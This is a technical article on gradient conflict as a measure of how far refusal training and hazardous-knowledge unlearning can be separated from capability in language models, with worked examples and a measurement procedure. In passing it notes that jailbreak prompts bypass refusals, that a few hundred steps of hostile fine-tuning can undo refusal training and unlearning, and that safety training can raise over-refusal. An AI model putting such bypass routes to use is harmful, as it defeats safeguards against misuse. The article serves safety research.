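# Gradient conflict as a measure of how far safety and capability can be separated in language models

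## Gradient conflict and what it is asked to show

Gradient conflict occurs when, at a given moment in training, a small change to a neural network that improves performance on one training objective worsens performance on another. The idea comes from multi-task learning, which trains a single network on several tasks at once. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gave the usual criterion, a negative cosine between the two gradients. Researchers working on language models have since applied the idea to safe behaviour and useful ability, such as mathematics or general knowledge. They hope the amount of conflict will show how separable the two are, meaning how far a developer can change a model's safety without damaging its ability, or delete dangerous knowledge without damaging related harmless knowledge.

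### Loss, gradient and training step

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given any text, it returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A loss is a single number that measures how badly the model performs on a set of examples. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over the examples. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The examples determine what the loss measures. Dangerous requests paired with refusals give a safety loss, and worked mathematics problems give a capability loss. Both losses can be computed at any setting of the weights.

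The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases and the others stay put, so a model with 6.9 billion weights has a gradient with 6.9 billion entries. Training repeats one move many times: compute the gradient, then shift every weight a little way against its slope. If θ stands for the weights, g_A for the gradient of loss A, and η for the step size, the move is

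θ_new = θ − η g_A

This step lowers loss A, provided η is small. Its effect on some other loss B, which played no part in choosing the step, follows from the slopes of B. Over a short enough distance a smooth loss changes almost in a straight line, so the change in B is the slope of B in each weight times the shift in that weight, summed over all the weights. Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives their inner product, written g_A · g_B. The shift is −η g_A, and so

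change in loss B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

When the inner product is negative, the right-hand side is positive and loss B rises. Dividing the inner product by the product of the two gradients' lengths gives their cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the gradients but not on how steep they are. It runs from −1 (opposed) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (aligned).

A model with two weights illustrates the rule. Let g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−1, 2), with η = 0.1. The inner product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. The lengths are √10 and √5, so the cosine is −1/√50, or about −0.14, an angle of roughly 98 degrees. A step on A moves the weights by (−0.3, −0.1), which lowers loss A by about 1.0 and raises loss B by about 0.1. A step on B with the same η would raise loss A by about 0.1 but lower loss B by only about 0.5.

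The rule is a first-order approximation. It drops terms that grow with the square of η, which can be large where a loss has high curvature, meaning that its slope changes quickly along the step. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same expansion to the safety training of reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. It compares an update on combined safety and reasoning data with an update on the reasoning data alone. The reasoning performance lost to the safety part in one step is −η times the inner product of the safety gradient and the reasoning gradient, plus terms of order η².

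### Two things people call safety

People use the word "safety" for two quite different training goals. One is a model that refuses harmful requests, and the other is a model that lacks the knowledge that would make its help harmful.

Refusal usually comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) described refusal as the main safeguard against misuse, but noted that the model still has the hazardous knowledge, which an attacker can obtain with a prompt crafted to get past the refusal (a jailbreak). A jailbreak can extract little from a model that lacks this knowledge. To measure such knowledge, they wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, designed to be closely related to hazardous information without containing it.

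Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, show how differently the two kinds of model behave. They trained one copy of the open model Qwen2.5-14B to refuse hazardous biology questions. They applied RMU to another, which pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards random directions. When given the WMDP biology questions without answer options, the refusal-trained copy declined 94.7% of them, while the RMU copy declined 0.4% and got 91.2% wrong. On ordinary virology questions, the original model answered 34.3% correctly. The refusal-trained copy answered 21.7% correctly and declined nearly half, while the RMU copy answered 24.7% correctly and declined none. The small gap between the two copies' scores means little because each method was run only once. A benchmark score alone would not have shown that one copy was declining to answer and the other was answering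 badly.

The general capability a model loses through safety training is usually called the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a model's score on a suite of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. They regard interference between gradients as one source of the tax, along with the choice of data, badly calibrated refusal, optimiser settings and the sensitivity of the benchmarks, so a measured tax does not prove that gradients conflict.

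*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal of unlearning as changing a model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or behaviour while its performance on unrelated tasks stays the same. The developer supplies a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and usually a retain set, the data on which performance should be preserved. Li and colleagues treat expert-level virology, such as reverse genetics (protocols for reconstructing viruses), as knowledge to forget and general biology as knowledge to retain.

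Collateral damage is the loss of wanted knowledge that unlearning causes. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) compare the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set, and count as collateral damage only the lost knowledge that the retrained model still has. This stricter standard is fair because some loss may come with the deletion itself. A model that never read any virology might well be worse at neighbouring microbiology too. The standard is usually too expensive to apply to language models.

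Dolgova and Stich also analyze linear regression, a simple case in which damage tracks gradient overlap almost exactly. Unlearning a single example by gradient ascent, which means stepping to raise the loss on it, adds error on a retained example. To leading order, this extra error grows with the square of the inner product between the two examples' features. An example's gradient in linear regression is its features multiplied by its current error and a constant, so overlapping features and overlapping gradients are nearly the same thing. In a language model, damage is not guaranteed to track gradient overlap this way.

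### Three questions inside the word "entangled"

Papers on both kinds of safety often describe safety as entangled with useful ability. This can mean that a training step on one harms the other, that no training could achieve both, or that the two use the same internal structure. These claims are easy to confuse, but one can be true when another is false.

The first-order rule determines whether a single small step on A harms B, but only at the current weights and on the examples used to compute the two losses.

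Two losses can both fall even when their gradients conflict, as the two-weight example shows. A step against the sum of its gradients, (2, 3), with the same η of 0.1, lowers loss A by about 0.9 and loss B by about 0.4. Some small step will lower both losses unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. So a negative cosine shows that training on A alone would hurt B for now, but it doesn't show whether training on both would succeed.

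*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical analysis of when the two objectives are incompatible. It considers fine-tuning on task data with a penalty, of strength λ, for loss on safety data. The upper bound on the capability lost is λ times a sum over the prompts that occur in both datasets. Each shared prompt adds its frequency in the safety data times the divergence between the two datasets' answers to it. If no prompt occurs in both, the bound is zero. By this analysis, refusing to help with a nerve agent need not compete with answering an algebra question correctly, and conflict is confined to prompts that one dataset pairs with a refusal and the other with an answer. The result assumes a model able to represent all the desired answers, and it describes the best solution without showing that training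 will find it. The experiments are also weaker support than the title suggests, because their "safety" data are general instructions from a dataset called Orca, not refusals.

Better evidence comes from changing the training method while keeping the goal. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, only on refusals of malicious requests. When they updated all the weights, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 18.3% to 0.05%, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 54.5 to 9.3. When they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, jailbreak success fell to 0.45% and MMLU only to 53.5. Someone who saw only the full-weight run might have concluded that refusal and knowledge were inseparable in this model. Even the drop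 to 9.3 probably has little to do with lost knowledge. Guessing on a four-option test scores about 25, so the model must often have failed to give an answer, and Mou and colleagues found that such models frequently refused harmless instructions. LoRA lowered MMLU more on Mistral-7B, from 56.8 to 53.4.

Protein models offer a cleaner case, because they can learn the same knowledge during pretraining or through later fine-tuning. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict hidden parts of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the data. Leaving out the viral proteins changed the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) at any model size, so a network can evidently learn both with almost no trade-off. But fine-tuning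 filtered models with 650 million weights on the missing viral proteins until viral performance recovered raised the non-viral loss by 0.011 to 0.026 nats. That increase is small beside the viral gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats that the fine-tuning closed. Still, the model trained on everything from the start avoided it, which suggests that the damage came from adding the viral proteins later and not from any incompatibility between the two bodies of knowledge.

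Gradient conflict is logically distinct from shared structure. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) defines entanglement as the degree to which the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to retain share representations, processing pathways or parameters. It sets out to test the intuition that more sharing makes it harder to remove one without hurting the other. If g_B in the example is replaced with (−1, 3), its inner product with (3, 1) is zero, so a small step on A does not change B to first order, even though both losses depend on both weights. A non-zero inner product does require at least one weight on which both losses depend, but almost any two losses in a language model meet that condition, so we learn very little from it.

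Claims about shared structure also depend heavily on what the researchers compared. Mou and colleagues report that LoRA refusal training moves the weights in directions largely orthogonal to the main directions of the original weight matrices. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, conclude that safety is "highly entangled" with general learning. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on mathematics problems with 20% harmful examples mixed in, then deleted from the resulting weight change the directions most prominent in the models' earlier alignment training. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Both findings may be correct, because the first compares a safety update with the existing weights and the second compares updates from different kinds of fine-tuning. Neither comparison measures the angle between a safety gradient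 and a capability gradient.

### The hypothesis, and why it matters

The hypothesis is that gradient conflict, which directly measures only the harm from one training step, also carries information about whether both goals are achievable and whether they share internal structure. This is plausible because any training recipe must repeatedly work around conflict that persists across many batches and stages of training, and because conflict can only arise in weights that affect both losses. Some researchers already use the angle between gradients as a diagnostic. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026), for example, uses it to score individual attention heads. The hypothesis would be doubtful if models with strong conflict turned out to be easy to train to both goals, or if heavy damage regularly followed a score near zero.

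The practical question is whether a developer can remove hazardous knowledge without losing too much of a model's other abilities. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Maiwald and colleagues, summarising earlier work, note that a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning can undo both refusal training and unlearning. Filtering out hazardous text before pretraining (the long first phase of training on general data) is harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights and saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, though they could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*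 (2026), however, describes filtering as effective and selective but not necessarily durable, and about 80 dollars of computing time restored the missing performance in the largest protein model studied by Maiwald and colleagues.

A developer with a finished model can try to unlearn the hazardous knowledge, filter the data and pretrain again at great expense, or keep the knowledge and restrict who may use it. Li and colleagues suggest a version of the third option, in which the public gets an unlearned model and approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, get the full one. The choice depends largely on how much legitimate virology or defensive security knowledge would be lost along with the hazardous part, and Barez and colleagues warn that entangled knowledge makes such side effects hard to predict. Computing two gradients takes almost no compute compared with a pretraining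 run. If the angle between them predicted the damage even roughly, a developer could find out which option was realistic before committing to any of them.

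## Choosing the safety loss, the capability loss and the checkpoint

A conflict score depends on the two losses, the examples used to compute them, and the checkpoint (the saved weights at which both gradients are computed). Changing any of these can change the score and even reverse its sign, without changing how separable safety is from capability.

### Refusals and reference models

The most direct safety loss is cross-entropy, the usual next-token loss, on refusals. If x is a harmful prompt, y a refusal, and p(y | x) the probability the model gives to the whole refusal, then

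L_refusal = −average of log p(y | x)

Developers often keep their safety data private, so outside researchers have to write or borrow a substitute. In their trade-off analysis, Chen, Shen and colleagues tested how much the choice of substitute matters. They trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, whose answers came from GPT-4, then fine-tuned it on other data while using one of two substitute sets to preserve the Orca behaviour. Both sets had the same prompts, but the one with GPT-4 answers preserved the behaviour better than the one with answers from an older model, text-davinci-003. Although Orca isn't a refusal dataset, the result suggests that the style of the answers matters as well as the prompts. A safety-trained model's own refusals are therefore probably the best substitute when its safety data is unpublished.

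Another option is to penalise divergence from an aligned reference model, one that already behaves safely. At each position in a text, the loss compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token v:

L_reference = average of Σ p_ref(v) log( p_ref(v) / p(v) )

SafeGrad, the method in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), computes its safety gradient from a reference-model loss. This kind of loss needs no hand-written refusals, but it penalises every departure from the reference model, including changes in tone and formatting, so part of its gradient may be unrelated to harm.

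A reference-model loss also cannot reveal conflict until the model differs from its reference. When the two are identical, the loss is at its minimum and its gradient is exactly zero. *MAAT* (Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this loss, with the two models' roles swapped, to protect retained knowledge during unlearning. Its reference is the starting model, so on the first step the retain gradient is zero and the check for conflict finds none, whatever the data.

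### Preference losses and their internal coupling

Preference losses use pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In safety training the preferred answer might be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful reply. The best-known example is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log( p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

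Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, β is a positive constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls whenever the gap between the two log-probabilities widens, but it doesn't constrain either of them separately.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what follows from this. Let a be the gradient of log p(y_w | x) and b the gradient of log p(y_l | x). After one small DPO step,

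change in log p(y_w | x) ≈ C (a · a − a · b)

change in log p(y_l | x) ≈ C (a · b − b · b)

where C is positive. The inner product a · b appears in both lines, so neither answer's probability moves independently of the other. They call this gradient entanglement, though it concerns two answers to one prompt and not safety and ability. The preferred answer becomes more likely only if a · b is smaller than a · a, and the rejected answer becomes less likely only if a · b is smaller than b · b.

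Suppose the log-probability gradients are a = (2, 1) for the preferred answer, a refusal, and b = (3, 2) for the rejected, harmful answer. Then a · a = 5, b · b = 13 and a · b = 8, so the preferred log-probability changes by −3C and the rejected one by −5C. The gap widens and the loss falls, but the refusal becomes less likely. If the two gradients were swapped, both answers would become more likely, including the harmful one.

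Yuan and colleagues saw the first pattern when they trained Mistral 7B on pairs of summaries with DPO, which lowered the probability of both summaries. Losses with an extra term that rewards the preferred summary raised both probabilities. The team then trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred answer became more likely when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", but less likely when both continued with the same words after the label. The cosine between a and b rose with the number of shared words, because identical words in similar contexts have nearly identical gradients.

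The condition predicted these runs imperfectly. In the longer sentiment answers, the measured inner products satisfied it, but the preferred answer still lost probability, perhaps because the first-order approximation was too loose. Neither experiment used safety data, where the coupling may be weaker because a refusal and a harmful reply usually share few words.

The DPO gradient is proportional to b − a, so its inner product with a capability gradient is the difference between two inner products, one for each answer. A conflict score near zero can mean either that neither answer has much to do with the capability, or that both do and their effects cancel. Computing the two inner products separately distinguishes these cases.

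### Unlearning losses and the sign trap

The simplest unlearning loss is that of gradient ascent, the ordinary loss with its sign reversed:

L_GA = average of log p(s)

over the texts s in the forget set. This quantity has no lower limit. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, point out that the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so the tokens the model has already unlearned get the largest weight. They hold this mainly responsible for the method's excessive damage.

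Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the rejected half of DPO. With p₀ for the probability under the original model,

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log( 1 + (p(s) / p₀(s))^β )

Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient with a weight of 2r / (1 + r) on each text, where r = (p(s) / p₀(s))^β. Before unlearning begins, r is 1 and so is the weight, which means that the two losses start with exactly the same gradient. The weight then shrinks as the text becomes less likely. A variant called SimNPO drops the original model and adjusts for the text's length, |s|, with a constant γ:

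L_SimNPO = −(2/β) × average of log σ( −(β/|s|) log p(s) − γ )

Its weights differ between texts from the first step.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, used both gradient ascent and NPO to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge from the same model. Gradient ascent cut the MMLU score from 59.8 to 26.6, while NPO left it at 52.9. NPO also removed less of the hazardous knowledge, lowering accuracy on the hazardous questions from 44.4% to 34.7%, compared with 23.4% for gradient ascent. Still, the two losses have the same starting gradient, so no gradient-conflict score measured at the start could have predicted the 26-point gap in MMLU.

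Many unlearning methods add a retain loss to the forget loss. A researcher measuring conflict should compute the forget gradient from the forget loss alone. If the retain loss is included, the inner product with the retain gradient includes that gradient's squared length, which is positive and can hide the conflict.

The sign of the score is easy to misread because it depends on which loss the researcher differentiates. Suppose the forget loss, −log p(s), has gradient (2, 1) and the retain loss has gradient (1, 2). Their inner product is 4. Unlearning raises the forget loss, so a step with learning rate η adds η(2, 1) to the weights and raises the retain loss by about 4η. A researcher who instead differentiates the unlearning objective, log p(s), gets (−2, −1) and an inner product of −4, although the step and the rise in the retain loss are the same.

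| Source of the forget gradient | Direction of the unlearning step | Inner product with the retain gradient that means interference |
|---|---|---|
| Plain forget loss, −log p(s) | Along the gradient | Positive |
| Unlearning objective, such as log p(s) or NPO | Against the gradient | Negative |

Both conventions are in use. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, and Yagnik and colleagues use the plain loss and treat a positive inner product as harmful. *Geometric-disentangement Unlearning* (2025) applies the same convention to each component, discarding the parts of the forget gradient that have the same sign as the retain gradient. Xiao and colleagues and Wang, Zhou and colleagues differentiate the objective, as do Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *GRU*, so for them a negative inner product is harmful. Refusal training avoids this ambiguity because it lowers both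 losses.

### What stands for capability

The capability loss is usually cross-entropy, −log p(s), over text that represents the ability to be kept. Using benchmark answers ties the loss to a familiar score, but the answer to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter, so the gradient reflects the format of the test as well as the knowledge. General text covers far more topics, but very little of it concerns a specialized subject such as virology, and an average over thousands of unrelated passages can hide strong interference with a few.

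A retain set close to the hazardous domain is the hardest test. Chen, Niu and colleagues found the least harm to the retain loss that a small step of limited length can do while raising the forget loss by a required amount. For gradients of fixed length, this minimum harm never decreases as the inner product between the two plain-loss gradients rises. If the forget and retain sets are identical, the inner product is as large as it can be, and forgetting necessarily destroys what should be kept. When the forget set is virology, general biology is much closer to that extreme than poetry or algebra.

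Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern. For the variant that best protected other knowledge, unlearning hazardous biology lowered the MMLU score only from 59.8 to 57.4. On a separate benchmark of facts about real-world entities, its score on questions neighbouring the deleted facts fell from 85.1 to 56.9. The forget sets and the scoring differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Overlap between the safety and capability data also affects fine-tuning with a safety penalty. When Chen, Shen and colleagues used Orca as their safety data, the penalty reduced capability least on a dataset of code changes and more on Alpaca, whose general instructions resemble Orca's. A researcher who measured conflict only against code would learn little about the effect on biology. The same caution applies to CAST, the head-scoring method from *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, because its scores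 depend on its calibration sets.

A retain set can also be too close to the hazardous material. If it includes passages that teach that material, the score will show strong interference, even though nobody wanted to keep those passages. Someone who knows the field has to decide which passages belong in the retain set before the measurement means much.

### The form of refusals, and harmless prompts

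Refusals tend to look alike. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined 256 examples from an existing safety-tuning dataset and found that most refusals opened with a stock refusal phrase and then gave a reason.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, shows how repeated openings affect gradients. With respect to the last layer's activations, the gradient for the first token of a refusal is

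g = −w_r + Wp

where w_r is the output vector of the correct token r, and Wp is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's predictions. If every refusal begins with "I", every example contributes the same −w_r. Unless the other term cancels it, the gradients bunch around one direction, whatever the harmful request was about.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured how much of the squared size of 200 gradients from Llama-2-7B-Chat lay in the ten strongest directions. The share was 0.29 for harmless prompts with helpful answers and 0.78 for harmful prompts with refusals. As a control, they attached the same refusals to the harmless prompts at random, and the share was 0.57, so more than half of the difference came from the refusals alone. Much of that was a shared average direction, because after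 they subtracted each group's mean gradient, the three shares fell to 0.24, 0.59 and 0.32 respectively. The random pairing may have distorted the control somewhat, since only the harmful prompts had refusals that fitted them.

A safety gradient computed from uniform refusals may conflict with a mathematics gradient largely because the refusals begin with "I'm sorry" and the mathematics answers begin with an equation. Varying how the refusals begin helps reduce this effect. A researcher can also compute the conflict score using refusals to harmless prompts. If the gradient from those refusals conflicts with the capability gradient just as strongly, the form of the refusals is the more likely explanation.

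Some safety datasets also contain harmless prompts with helpful answers, which discourage the model from refusing everything. These prompts are useful in training, but including them in the safety loss can hide gradient conflict. Suppose the gradient from harmful prompts has an inner product of −2 with the capability gradient, and the gradient from harmless prompts has an inner product of 3. An equal mixture gives 0.5, which indicates no conflict. The harmless prompts should therefore have a separate gradient.

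Harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, also need separate treatment. Chen, Hao and colleagues compared a refusal and a helpful answer to each such prompt. Training on harmful prompts favours the refusal if the harmful-prompt gradient has a larger inner product with the refusal's loss gradient than with the helpful answer's. Both inner products can be positive, in which case the update makes both answers more likely but still favours the refusal, so over-refusal can grow without any negative inner product.

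A sufficient condition for this effect held for 70% to 84% of the prompts tested, across three models and five checkpoints. It predicted shifts for individual prompts only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.37 between the predicted and actual shifts towards refusal after a step at the normal learning rate.

### When to take the gradients

Before safety training, the score estimates how teaching refusals would affect a model that doesn't yet refuse. After safety training, it is better suited to estimating whether new capability training would weaken the refusals. The two scores can differ, so it makes sense to measure both. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares gradients from two sets of insecure-code examples, one aligned and one misaligned, in both the instruction-tuned model and its base model. It subtracts the average similarity from each value, so a negative result means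 "less similar than average" and need not indicate conflict.

The score can also change quickly during training. Wang, Wang and colleagues tracked it during unlearning on TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the cosine between the unlearning and retain gradients dropped sharply while the retain loss rose. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tracked the inner product over about 60 steps of gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B. It began near zero, became extremely negative, particularly between steps 20 and 40, and then returned towards zero after most of the damage to the model had occurred. A single measurement at the start or end would have missed the conflict.

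Successful training also weakens the safety gradient. In DPO, the weight on each pair is σ(−m), where m is the margin by which the model favours the preferred answer, relative to the reference. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains that this weight starts at 0.5 and falls as the margin grows. At a margin of 4 it is about 0.02, so the remaining gradient comes mostly from pairs the model has not yet learned. The gradient of cross-entropy on refusals shrinks in a similar way once the model refuses confidently. Cosine similarity does not show either decline because it ignores the gradient's length.

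The inner product can also be misleading when the model doesn't currently show the behaviour under study. In a weight matrix, the gradient for each weight is the activation entering it multiplied by the error signal coming back from the loss. If a safety-trained model refuses a question about nerve agents, the activations that would carry the answer may stay close to zero, and so will the gradients of the weights they feed. The inner product with a chemistry gradient could then be tiny even if the model uses those weights for ordinary chemistry.

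The researcher therefore has to elicit the behaviour and take the gradient while it is active. One can elicit it, for example, by supplying the start of an answer or by fine-tuning the model briefly until it gives one. The unlearning method RepSelect includes an elicitation step. Yagnik and colleagues went further and trained the target facts into their models before trying to remove them, so they knew the models contained those facts.

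## Computing the score and separating it from noise

Estimates of the safety and capability gradients come from a limited number of examples, so the score contains sampling noise as well as any real conflict. The noise makes real conflict look weaker than it is and can give two unrelated losses a nonzero score.

### The procedure

With the losses and the checkpoint chosen, the measurement has five steps.

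1. Draw at least two batches of safety examples and two of capability examples, with no example in more than one batch.
2. Compute the gradient of each batch's loss without changing the weights. If a batch is too large for memory, process it in pieces and average their gradients.
3. For a safety gradient g_A and a capability gradient g_B, compute the inner product, the two lengths and the cosine. Also compute the cosine between the two safety gradients, and between the two capability gradients.
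4. Repeat with fresh batches.
5. Report the mean cosine with an interval, the lengths, and the share of safety–capability pairs whose inner product is negative.

One gradient of a model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. But the inner product of two gradients is a sum over weights, so a program can compute it one weight matrix at a time. It can also use only some of the entries. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026), which compares the gradients of many vision-and-language datasets, keeps every fifth entry and gets cosines that correlate above 0.98 with those from the full gradients. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* uses only the last attention projection layer, which still gives more than 26 million values per example.

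The lengths of the two gradients affect whether a step on the summed loss lowers both losses. *Routing Is Not Enough* (2026) measured a cosine of −0.42 ± 0.11 between code and medical gradients in one small adapter of a language model. The code gradient had length 0.43 and the medical gradient 2.13, so their inner product was about −0.38, which is larger in magnitude than the code gradient's squared length of 0.18. Within that adapter, a small step against the sum of the two gradients would therefore raise the code loss. If the lengths had been equal and the cosine the same, the step would have lowered both losses.

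The interval should reflect the number of independent batches. Pairing ten safety gradients with ten capability gradients gives 100 cosines from only 20 batches, so treating the cosines as independent makes the interval too narrow. Without an interval, noise is easy to mistake for a real effect. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) reports a cosine of −0.0002 ± 0.028 between two tasks and interprets it as suggesting slight conflict.

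Noise also affects the share of conflicting pairs. If the cosine averages 0.02 and varies between batches roughly normally, with a standard deviation of 0.05, about a third of the pairs will conflict even though the two losses are slightly aligned on average.

Larger batches can't correct for differences between the examples used for each task. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026), which studies molecular property prediction, warns that gradients computed on different molecules may reflect differences between the molecules rather than between the tasks. When tasks shared fewer than 30% of their molecules, the gradient scores no longer correlated significantly with the empirical relationships between tasks. Harmful requests and algebra problems share no examples, so a safety–capability score always mixes a difference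 in objective with a difference in text. The control suggested earlier, refusals to harmless prompts, helps to tell the two apart.

### How large a score chance can produce

Two unrelated gradients will almost never be exactly at right angles. To see how far from zero chance can take the cosine, fix one direction in n dimensions and pick another at random. Only the angle matters, so we can turn the axes until the fixed direction lies along the first one. The cosine is then the first entry of the random direction, scaled to length 1. The squares of its n entries add up to 1, and no entry is special, so each square averages 1/n. The cosine itself averages zero, and its standard deviation is

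chance spread = 1/√n

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution and applies it to text embeddings with 768 dimensions. The standard deviation for these embeddings is 0.036, and more than 99.7% of random pairs fall within three standard deviations of the mean.

For 7 billion weights the spread is 0.000012, but this calculation assumes that gradients are equally likely to point in any direction, and they aren't. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a cosine of 0.02 between the gradients from harmless user data and safety data, which would be overwhelming evidence of a relationship if that assumption held.

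When gradients vary more in some directions than in others, an effective dimension has to replace n. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the independent directions, it is

n_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

*Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a physics paper, derives the spread of scores expected by chance. It is approximately 1/√n_eff, where n_eff is the effective number of directions, provided that a few directions don't dominate. With 1,000 equally important directions the spread is 0.03, so a score of 0.02 could easily be chance. If a single direction accounted for a tenth of the variance, n_eff could not exceed 100, and the spread would be about 0.1 regardless of how many weights the model had.

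Low effective dimensions are plausible. *SALT* (2026) uses the same ratio, called the participation ratio, and finds that the gradients of individual answers in reinforcement learning concentrate in few dimensions. The shares that Chen, Hao and colleagues found in the ten strongest directions also suggest low effective dimensions. By the formula, n_eff is at most about 16 for refusals of harmful prompts and about 119 for helpful answers to harmless ones. These limits are only a rough guide to a safety–capability score, because they describe single examples and include each group's average direction. Two groups concentrated in different directions would also overlap less by chance than either limit implies. The ratio cannot exceed the number of gradients used to compute it, so 200 examples are too few to detect 1,000 effective dimensions.

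Chance scores may not centre on zero either. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) shows that if the gradients of all tasks share a dominant direction, the cosine between two supervised fine-tuning tasks has a positive lower limit. If unrelated supervised losses typically scored 0.1, a score of 0.02 would be unusually low. Reinforcement learning cancels the shared part when its weights on good and bad answers sum to zero.

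*Architecture-driven Shift* (2026) goes further and attributes any significant cosine in a wide layer mainly to the tasks. That follows only if the effective dimension is large, which a wide layer doesn't guarantee. It is better to compute the safety gradient's cosine with the gradients of a few dozen losses that have no plausible connection to safety, such as next-token prediction on recipes or sports reports, and see where the capability score falls among them. This comparison accounts for both the spread and the centre of the cosines that unrelated losses produce.

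Another response to small scores is to count fewer weights. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared training gradients with the direction from a model's aligned weights back to its pretrained ones. Over all weights, the cosines were about 0.006, which the paper attributes to the number of dimensions. Scoring only the weights that alignment had changed most raised the average cosine in one matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.029 to 0.119. The larger number is easier to read but isn't stronger evidence by itself, because keeping one weight in sixteen also makes the spread expected by chance four times as large, if all directions are equally likely. The number of dimensions also doesn't explain low cosines between related gradients, since high dimension makes only unrelated vectors nearly orthogonal, whereas batch noise pushes related ones apart.

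### How batch noise shrinks the score

A gradient computed on a batch is the true gradient plus an error that averages zero. If the errors in the safety and capability gradients are independent, they cancel out of the inner product on average. They don't cancel out of the lengths, because an error in a random direction makes a vector longer. For a batch of B examples,

average squared length = |g|² (1 + ν/B)

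where ν, the noise scale, is the variance of a single example's gradient, summed over all weights and divided by |g|². The cosine divides an inner product that is right on average by lengths that are too large, so it comes out too close to zero.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, worked this out for reinforcement learning, comparing a noisy batch gradient with the true one. If c is the cosine without noise, the expected cosine is approximately c / √(1 + ν/B). The error is at most the standard deviation of the batch gradient's squared length divided by the average squared length, so the formula is reliable when gradients from different batches have similar lengths.

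They don't treat the case where both gradients are noisy, but the same reasoning extends to it. Each gradient contributes its own factor:

measured cosine ≈ true cosine / √( (1 + ν_A/B_A)(1 + ν_B/B_B) )

The noise scales needn't be known, because the procedure's third step supplies what is needed. Two gradients of the same loss, computed on disjoint batches of the same size, have a true cosine of 1. Their measured cosine, r, is therefore about 1/(1 + ν/B), and

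measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_A r_B)

Suppose two safety gradients have a cosine of 0.25 with each other, and two capability gradients have a cosine of 0.16. The square root of 0.25 × 0.16 is 0.2, so a true cosine of −0.5 between safety and capability will be measured as −0.10. Dividing −0.10 by 0.2 recovers the true value. Psychologists use the same formula to correct correlations between unreliable tests.

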